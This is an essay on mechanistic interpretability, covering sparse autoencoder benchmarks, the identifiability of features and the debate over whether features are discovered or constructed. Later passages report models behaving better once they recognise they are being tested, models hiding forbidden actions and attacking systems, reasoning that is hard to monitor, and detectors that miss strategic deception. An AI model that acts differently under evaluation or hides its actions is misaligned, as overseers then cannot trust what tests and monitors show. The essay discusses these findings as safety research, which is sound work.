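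The unwanted effects were predictable because they added up. For example, if steering "positive" raised the score for "science" by 1 and steering "science" raised it by 3, steering both raised it by almost exactly 4. Mueller and colleagues infer that the latents act on separate subspaces, but additivity alone doesn't show this. If the rest of the network were linear, the effects of any two latents would add up, even if both pointed in nearly the same direction.

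### Planted features

Researchers can generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen, so they know every direction a tool should find. Labelled sentences don't provide this, because the labels don't show how a network stores the concepts.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The best type was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations on its own. Its latents reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting their closest features, while probes trained with labels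 averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Every planted feature is a direction, so curved concepts can't explain the SAEs' errors.

Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to whether an SAE had recovered the right features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features even less well. They seem to have improved the reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions.

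The ranking of methods also depends on which features researchers plant in the synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs led on SynthSAEBench, but they recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. That test put 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was typically 0.35–0.4, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. It also gave the SAEs one latent for every feature. Nobody knows which of these synthetic datasets is more like a language model's activations.

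When features overlap, apparent evidence for one may come from another. Most SAEs compute each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when activations are noisy and two features overlap at an angle, no function of one such sum can give the exact probability that either feature is present.

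Their alternative, BeFOND, has no encoder. It revises all the latents together over several steps, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of an activation. It also adjusts the training of the dictionary so that rare features don't learn more slowly than common ones. On SynthSAEBench, with as many latents as features, it recovered the features better than every other method tested. The researchers also compared methods on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries with 524,288 latents:

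| Method | Detecting a concept with one latent | Changing one fact and preserving others |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of text | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Stepwise inference with ordinary dictionary training | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The last row suggests that revising latents in steps is not enough without a better way to learn the dictionary.

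Tests on real language models need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two common tests, which remove latents and measure the damage to a probe, could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. Different metrics ranked very different SAEs fairly similarly (average correlation 0.44), but the correlation was only 0.08 for SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings. Of 34 metrics, 7 could reliably distinguish such variants, and 4 of those measured reconstruction.

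The two tests in the table are among the more dependable. When Chanin repeated them on one Gemma Scope SAE, the noise was low enough for a difference of about 0.004 to be meaningful. BeFOND's leads of 0.015 and 0.07 are much larger, and its results hardly varied between training runs. But these scores measure how useful a dictionary is, so two methods could get the same score with different latents.

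### One kind of network, two explanations

Researchers can disagree about features even when they can inspect every weight. A well-known case involves small networks that learned to multiply elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways to rearrange three objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that gives the same result as doing one and then the other.

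*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks with representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices. If the three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. On this account, the network converts both inputs into matrices and multiplies them. To compare the product with each possible answer, it multiplies the product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal. The right answer gives the identity matrix, with a total of 2. A wrong answer gives either a reflection, with a total of 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, with a total of −1.

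Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks that combine rearrangements of five and six objects and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a class of group elements that differ only by members of a chosen subgroup. For three objects, the rearrangements that move the object in position 3 to position 1 form a coset. If the first input moves 3 to 1 and the second moves 1 to 2, together they move 3 to 2, which leaves two of the six possible answers. Tracking one more object leaves a single answer.

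The features in the first account are matrix entries, and in the second they are facts about where objects go, but one neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1, and a neuron takes the value of the position that the second input moves to 2 and subtracts the value of the position to which the first input moves 3. The result is 0 exactly when the combined rearrangement moves 3 to 2. For example, if the first input moves 3 to 1 and the second moves 1 to 2, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. (A ReLU neuron also outputs 0 for negative results, so the network needs a partner neuron that subtracts in the opposite order.) Both values depend only on cosets. They are also weighted sums of matrix entries, because any three values that add up to zero are the heights of the corners of some equilateral triangle. Finding these matrices in a network's weights therefore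 doesn't rule out the coset account.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested explanations by turning them into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy. The group of rearrangements of five objects has 120 elements, so the simplest proof runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of elements. An explanation can shorten the proof, for example by establishing that the network treats certain inputs alike, so that one calculation covers all of them. The proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, so a vague or incomplete explanation proves only a low minimum accuracy.

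The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, and then developed a fuller description that includes elements of both. Its proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every pair, but the description still has gaps, because the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. The dispute therefore ended without either earlier account prevailing. Failing to produce a guarantee doesn't make those accounts false, since an explanation can be correct about some features and still describe too little of how the network combines them.

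### Which assumptions make the answer unique

An SAE has much less information than these researchers had, because it learns from activations without knowing the task. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone can't reveal hidden factors, even if the factors are independent of each other.

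Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent numbers, size and brightness, that follow the same bell curve. A plot of many such pairs is a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are scaled versions of size plus brightness and size minus brightness. The cloud looks the same, so these mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could start from the mixtures, rotate them back, and draw exactly the same pictures. We could not tell from any number of pictures which pair the original program used. The same works for continuous factors with other distributions if we stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

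The proof does not rule out that methods do better in practice, because real methods and data add assumptions. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. The random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) presents a general method for finding which redefinitions of the concepts remain possible under a given set of assumptions. It divides an explanation of the activations into a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. A researcher lists every redefinition allowed by the assumptions about the distribution, then every redefinition allowed by the assumptions about the rule. Under some technical conditions, only redefinitions on both lists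 remain possible.

In the example with size and brightness, a rotation is on both lists if the rule can be any linear map. If the two factors follow some other distribution, rotating them usually makes them dependent, which removes the rotation from the first list. The framework recovers several older theorems in this way:

| Assumptions | What the activations leave open |
|---|---|
| Independent concepts, any one-to-one rule | Many redefinitions, including nonlinear mixtures |
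| Independent concepts with equal variance, linear rule | Rotations and reflections |
| The same, with at most one bell-shaped concept | Order and sign |
| At most s active concepts, linear rule, any 2s directions linearly independent | Order and scale |
| At most s active concepts, linear rule | More than order and scale in some cases |

(For the third row, Squires and Ravikumar mention only the order. But reversing a concept's sign also preserves all the assumptions, provided that one reverses its direction too.)

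The last row lists the usual assumptions behind SAEs, and the row above it includes a condition they lack. The dictionary with entries a, b and a + b shows why this condition matters. Any two of these entries are linearly independent, so if every input contains only one concept, the concepts are unique up to order and scale. If inputs can contain two, an activation of a + b could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

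Randomly chosen directions easily meet the extra condition. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the condition would almost certainly hold for up to 1,152 active concepts. The theorem's less visible assumption, that any s concepts can occur together at any strengths, is harder to satisfy. Language often violates it. For example, the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S", and SAEs absorb one feature into another in cases like this.

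Training can also miss the answer even when it is unique. In another test by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 planted features were equally common, and about 20 were active at a time. The random directions almost certainly met the condition for up to 50 active features, so the data came close to satisfying the theorem's assumptions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

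Labels can replace some of these assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar cite work in which labels or interventions make the concepts identifiable even when the rule is much more general than a linear map. Probes are trained on such labels, which may be one reason they do better than SAEs in tests with known answers.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Some researchers look for agreement between networks instead. If networks with different starting weights learn the same features, those features may reflect the task or the data rather than the accidents of one training run.

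Superposition can hide features that two networks share. For example, a neuron in one network may respond to a single feature, while the closest neuron in another network mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones. If the three features have equal variance, the neurons' correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether SAEs could reveal such hidden matches. They trained pairs of small networks on 64 artificial features, changing only the random seed within each pair, and found that the two networks mixed their shared features differently. They then trained an SAE on each network. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, the SAE latents matched much better than the neurons did. With 8 neurons, the latents matched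 less well, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features.

The results for image classifiers also varied, depending on the network, the layer and the measure of agreement. In a pair of vision transformers, latents matched better than neurons in both layers tested. In a pair of ResNet50 networks, they matched better in a late layer but worse in a middle one. Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network from the other. Latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But latents predicted latents less well than neurons predicted neurons, which the researchers suspect is because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

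The researchers also compared the classifiers with brain scans of people looking at images. For one participant, replacing neurons with latents improved predictions of brain activity by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the vision transformer, and results for three others were similar. This comparison is more informative than a match between two sets of latents, because nobody had trained an SAE on the brain data. Still, Longon and colleagues can't inspect the classifiers' true features, and they accept that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

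Agreement between models under one tool is weaker evidence for a feature than agreement between tools, because the tool itself may have produced the feature. Suppose two networks both represent A and B and nothing else, along different directions. An SAE with three latents, trained on each network, could learn "A", "B" and "A and B together". The third latent would be active on the same inputs in both networks, so it would match perfectly, although neither network has a third feature. Testing more networks with the same tool could repeat the mistake. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that even two networks with random weights could agree in this way, on latents for individual words.

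A second tool helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Probes and SAEs both represent concepts as directions, so they could miss the same curved concept, and if both are trained on the same texts, they could pick up the same accidental pattern. But probes aren't trained to merge two concepts for sparsity, so a probe could expose absorption in the study of first letters, where comparing SAEs with each other would have made the faulty latents look normal.

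## Are features discovered or constructed?

Statisticians had a similar dispute about factor analysis long before sparse autoencoders existed. In factor analysis, a researcher explains the correlations between many test scores with a few hidden factors and names each one, for example "verbal ability". *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers then treat these factors as things that exist in their own right, when "verbal ability" is only shorthand for what certain tests have in common. Everitt added that a factor can still be useful if a scientist's theory already includes something it could stand for.

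An SAE latent named "coffee" is open to the same complaint as a factor in test scores named "verbal ability". But researchers can change any number inside a network and see what happens, whereas psychologists couldn't raise or lower a pupil's verbal ability. This gives researchers much better evidence than test scores, but they still disagree about whether features belong to the network or to the description of it.

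Some of the disagreement comes from the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can mean something inside a model or a property of the input. The paper borrows a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle, which is the part of a system that carries a representation, and its content, which is what it represents. For example, the vehicle could be a direction in activation space and its content the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher could discover a vehicle and still have a choice of names for its content.

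### Realism and natural latents

Realists hold that a trained network has a definite set of features and that better tools come closer to the full list. Cammarata is a realist about vehicles, the parts of a network that carry content. He thinks a network's own neurons and circuits are its building blocks, and that researchers should study them directly instead of training a second model to extract features they have hypothesised. He is less strict about the content itself. Whether two similar idioms in different languages count as one thing affects his figures, but he doesn't think the choice matters much.

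Realism would explain why some descriptions work on inputs that nobody used to write them. For example, Tigges and colleagues' AI agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a huge collection of text. This doesn't prove realism, because a description can fit every ordinary input without matching the variables the network computes with, as in the giraffe example.

The case for realism would be stronger if the world pushed every network towards the same features. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that it does, because only a few summaries of the world are useful for prediction, and very different minds will end up with roughly the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when two minds are guaranteed to share a concept. (Their "latents" are hidden variables in a statistical model, not entries in an SAE's dictionary.)

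Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so you can measure it in either one. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one part don't help you predict the molecules in the other.

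If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, then anyone who knows Bob's variables can work out Alice's. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so it is information they share, and Bob's variables must account for everything they share. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable must then follow from that one alone.

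The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely, a person who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. This information is therefore almost redundant between the batches, and anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always name the more common side.

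A natural latent doesn't always exist. For example, the true temperature explains why two unreliable thermometers agree, but neither reading determines the true temperature. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and a different division could give a different natural latent or none.

For interpretability, the bigger difficulty is that the theorem concerns what information is present, not how it is encoded. It guarantees that someone could compute Alice's concept from Bob's variables, but the computation may be complicated. In Othello, a disc's colour follows from who owns it and whose turn it is, so this kind of guarantee would hold whether the network stored colour or ownership, and it wouldn't have told researchers which labels to use. Similarly, seven separate latents for the days of the week could carry the same information as a circle of days.

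Wentworth and Lorell offer two pieces of evidence that concepts converge: children learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks. But language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts, and image classifiers learn from photographs that people chose to take. Shared training data could produce much of the agreement between networks, even if the world could be divided up in many other ways.

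### What a complete list would leave out

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many properties as directions. But in 2024 he argued against the stronger view that everything a network represents is a direction and that people can understand each direction on its own. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. He thinks much work on SAEs takes this view for granted.

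Smith doubts that there are simple concepts for such a list to contain. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Making the list longer doesn't necessarily help. An SAE with one latent for every training example could reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't see the point of a number system.

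Some variables may also have a clear role in a computation but no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count. If a network had such a counter, a researcher would struggle to name it from the passages that activated it, because its role only makes sense as part of the procedure.

Smith's last argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. For example, AlphaZero may choose one chess move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the positions it led to were better on average. The program may have no part that represents a reason for the choice.

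The chess example is weaker than it looks because the search is ordinary code outside the network, and it stores a value for each position it evaluates. The reasons are therefore on record, although nobody could read them all. Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights.

Smith's view is also hard to refute. If researchers can't find a feature for some piece of knowledge, Smith can say that the network has the knowledge without representing it, and a realist can blame the tool. Researchers could make progress by editing the network and testing what changes. If it stores a rule for how knights move, some small change to its activations should alter how it treats all knights without affecting the other pieces. If the knowledge is spread over many separate habits, researchers should only be able to change it case by case.

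Tools that find features can show that a network represents something dangerous, but finding no dangerous features doesn't show that the network is safe.

### Judging a decomposition by its use

Smith and seven colleagues later wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains why their team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They want to judge every method, including ambitious reverse engineering, by what it achieves on tasks with measurable results.

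They reached this view partly through their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but they couldn't say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned far more from testing SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE latents would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what to look for should build a dataset for it instead.

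Their main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They got the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

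This experiment comes close to meeting the philosopher Ian Hacking's standard for calling something real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking described physicists who sprayed electrons onto a tiny metal ball to change its charge while they searched for quarks. He argued that once scientists can use electrons to investigate something else, they have good reason to believe electrons exist, even if theories about them change. Anthropic's researchers similarly used awareness of tests to investigate misalignment.

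But the physicists knew what an electron would do to the charge. If the vector also made Sonnet 4.5 less careful in general, the 8% could be a side effect rather than behaviour the model had been hiding. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Even a pragmatist has to know what the vector represents to interpret the result. Changing behaviour isn't enough to show this, because a direction can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, as researchers found in GPT-2.

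Good results on a task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a test and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. If they are right, pragmatists need the kind of evidence about a model's internals that they had hoped to do without.

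Another worry is that researchers will pursue better scores instead of understanding. According to a forum post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model, so only work that improves the score survives. The DeepMind team had already addressed this worry by arguing that a task can itself measure understanding. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it.

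Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim was once to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction.

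Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. They may learn less from a model's written reasoning than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good reasons to put other work first, but a realist could accept all of them, because they aren't evidence that no correct decomposition exists.

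### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues ask what researchers can establish with the interactions available to them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't find out whether a model represents the two separately, just as people without a magnet can't learn which of two iron filings is magnetised.

They sort claims into three levels, using refusal as an example:

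- Association: the activations predict whether the model will refuse a request.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Activations could predict refusal, for instance, because an earlier layer represents something else that affects both. This table gives some of their comparisons:

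| Method | Claim a researcher may want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A classifier can read the concept from the activations |
| SAE | The latents match a unique set of concepts | The latents are a sparse way to rebuild the training data |
| Automated description | The latent stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the latent is active on new text |
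| Removing a circuit | This is the mechanism for the behaviour | Removing it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Adding a vector | The model has a variable for this concept | The vector gives some control over the behaviour |

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the researchers treated as potentially causal. Someone who takes it to mean only "allows a classifier to predict" would find fewer such claims.

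How much evidence researchers need that they have found the true features depends on the task. Suppose the true directions for features A and B are a and b, but a tool finds a + b and a − b. A linear classifier can still detect A, because adding the two directions gives 2a. Changing A without changing B requires the separate directions. Two tools can therefore find different sets of features that work equally well for classification, even though only one set is suitable for editing.

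Anyone with access to a network can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can rerun history without a particular event. It is therefore too pessimistic to call counterfactual claims about networks largely unverifiable. If the researcher specifies the change exactly, running the network shows what would have happened on that prompt. It is harder to show that the result holds for other prompts and that no other mechanism would have produced it.

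Researchers' position limits what they can know about a network's features, but those features can exist before any method identifies them. A realist can accept everything in the table and still hold that the network has definite features that current methods can't single out.

Other philosophers have argued that theory affects observation itself. Norwood Russell Hanson (1958) imagined two astronomers watching the dawn. The one who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth sees the Sun rise, while the one who believes that the Earth goes round the Sun sees the horizon drop away. Thomas Kuhn (1962) described an experiment in which people who briefly saw miscoloured playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, confidently named a normal card. Something similar probably happened when annotators found patterns in random directions, and when researchers interpreted neurons that respond to symmetrical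 objects as responding to dogs.

Theory doesn't decide everything, however. With Othello-GPT, the researchers' assumption about black and white determined what they tested but not the result.

### More than one correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. When a larger SAE splits one latent into several, the split is a problem only if one version has to be right. Researchers often treat it as a problem because they can't tell which version is right.

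Biologists use more than one level of description. They can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more real than the other, and the best choice depends on what the biologist wants to explain. Williams and colleagues recommend the same attitude to neural networks, where one decomposition may be better for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception. They still require each decomposition to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

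The comparison with biology is limited. The ion channels explain how the neuron fires, so descriptions of the two are compatible. But two SAEs trained with different seeds describe the same activations at the same level, and neither explains the other. Their features differ, which could mean that there are several good descriptions or that at least one SAE is wrong.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Suppose one rule for a string of 1,000 zeros and ones takes 20 bits to state and gets 20 digits wrong, while another takes 120 bits and gets 10 wrong. Locating each mistake takes about 10 bits, so both descriptions total about 220 bits, far fewer than 1,000. Both patterns are real on Dennett's account, and the string gives no further reason to prefer one. Similarly, a small dictionary with a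 large error and a large dictionary with a small error can tie in total description length.

Whether a pattern counts as real by this standard depends on which data the description has to shorten. A "giraffe" latent shortens the description of a network's activations, so it picks out a real pattern in them. Attributes such as size and tail length may give a shorter description when the goal is to predict what the network does after an intervention. Once researchers have chosen the data, they don't get to decide whether a pattern shortens the description of that data.

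### Testing the positions

The positions lead to different expectations about whether tools will agree:

| Position | Expected agreement between tools | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Increases as tools improve, even if they make different assumptions | Apply old and new tools of several kinds to one network |
| Natural latents | Highest for concepts that separate parts of the input each reveal | Measure how well each half of a text reveals a concept, then compare tools |
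| Smith's view | Some shared features, but no list that covers everything | See whether the unexplained part stops shrinking as lists grow |
| Pragmatism | Not required, since different features can do the same job | Compare the features of tools with equal scores |
| Dependence on interaction | Low where the evidence fits several answers, and higher after new kinds of evidence | Add texts or interventions that separate the answers |
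| Pluralism | Some lasting disagreements, with each description better for some purpose | Compare two descriptions on several tasks |

Realism is the hardest position to test, because a realist can always attribute conflicting results to the limits of current tools, and tools that share an assumption can give the same wrong result. The networks that multiply group elements are a fairer test because researchers could inspect every weight. The fullest account of these networks combines parts of two rival explanations, as a realist would expect, but it still has gaps.

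The evidence on natural latents is mixed. The latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable across seeds tended to respond to spelling. This fits the idea, since the rest of a text usually doesn't reveal how one word begins. But latents for phrases such as "so as to" were stable, even though the rest of a text doesn't usually reveal those either.

The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct is the relevant measure for Smith's view. The DeepMind team sees no sign that this error is going away. Smith would predict this, but the error could also come from features that exist but have the wrong shape for an SAE to capture, such as curves.

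The dependence on interaction has some direct support, since most of the methods Mueller and colleagues compared did worse when two properties were strongly linked in the training sentences. The position also implies that more data of the same kind won't help researchers choose between features that fit the data equally well. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, where some latents stayed unstable despite long training. Researchers could test the position further by giving SAEs with different seeds the results of the same interventions and checking whether the unstable latents start to match.

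A pluralist needs a case where each of two descriptions predicts something the other misses. SAEs are better for exploration and purpose-built datasets are better for known concepts, but that isn't enough, since both could be detecting the same features with different success. Bushnaq's imaginary network doesn't provide such a case either, because only the attributes predict the unicorn. A pluralist would have to find something the list of animals predicts better, or argue that a shorter description is worth having even when it predicts less.
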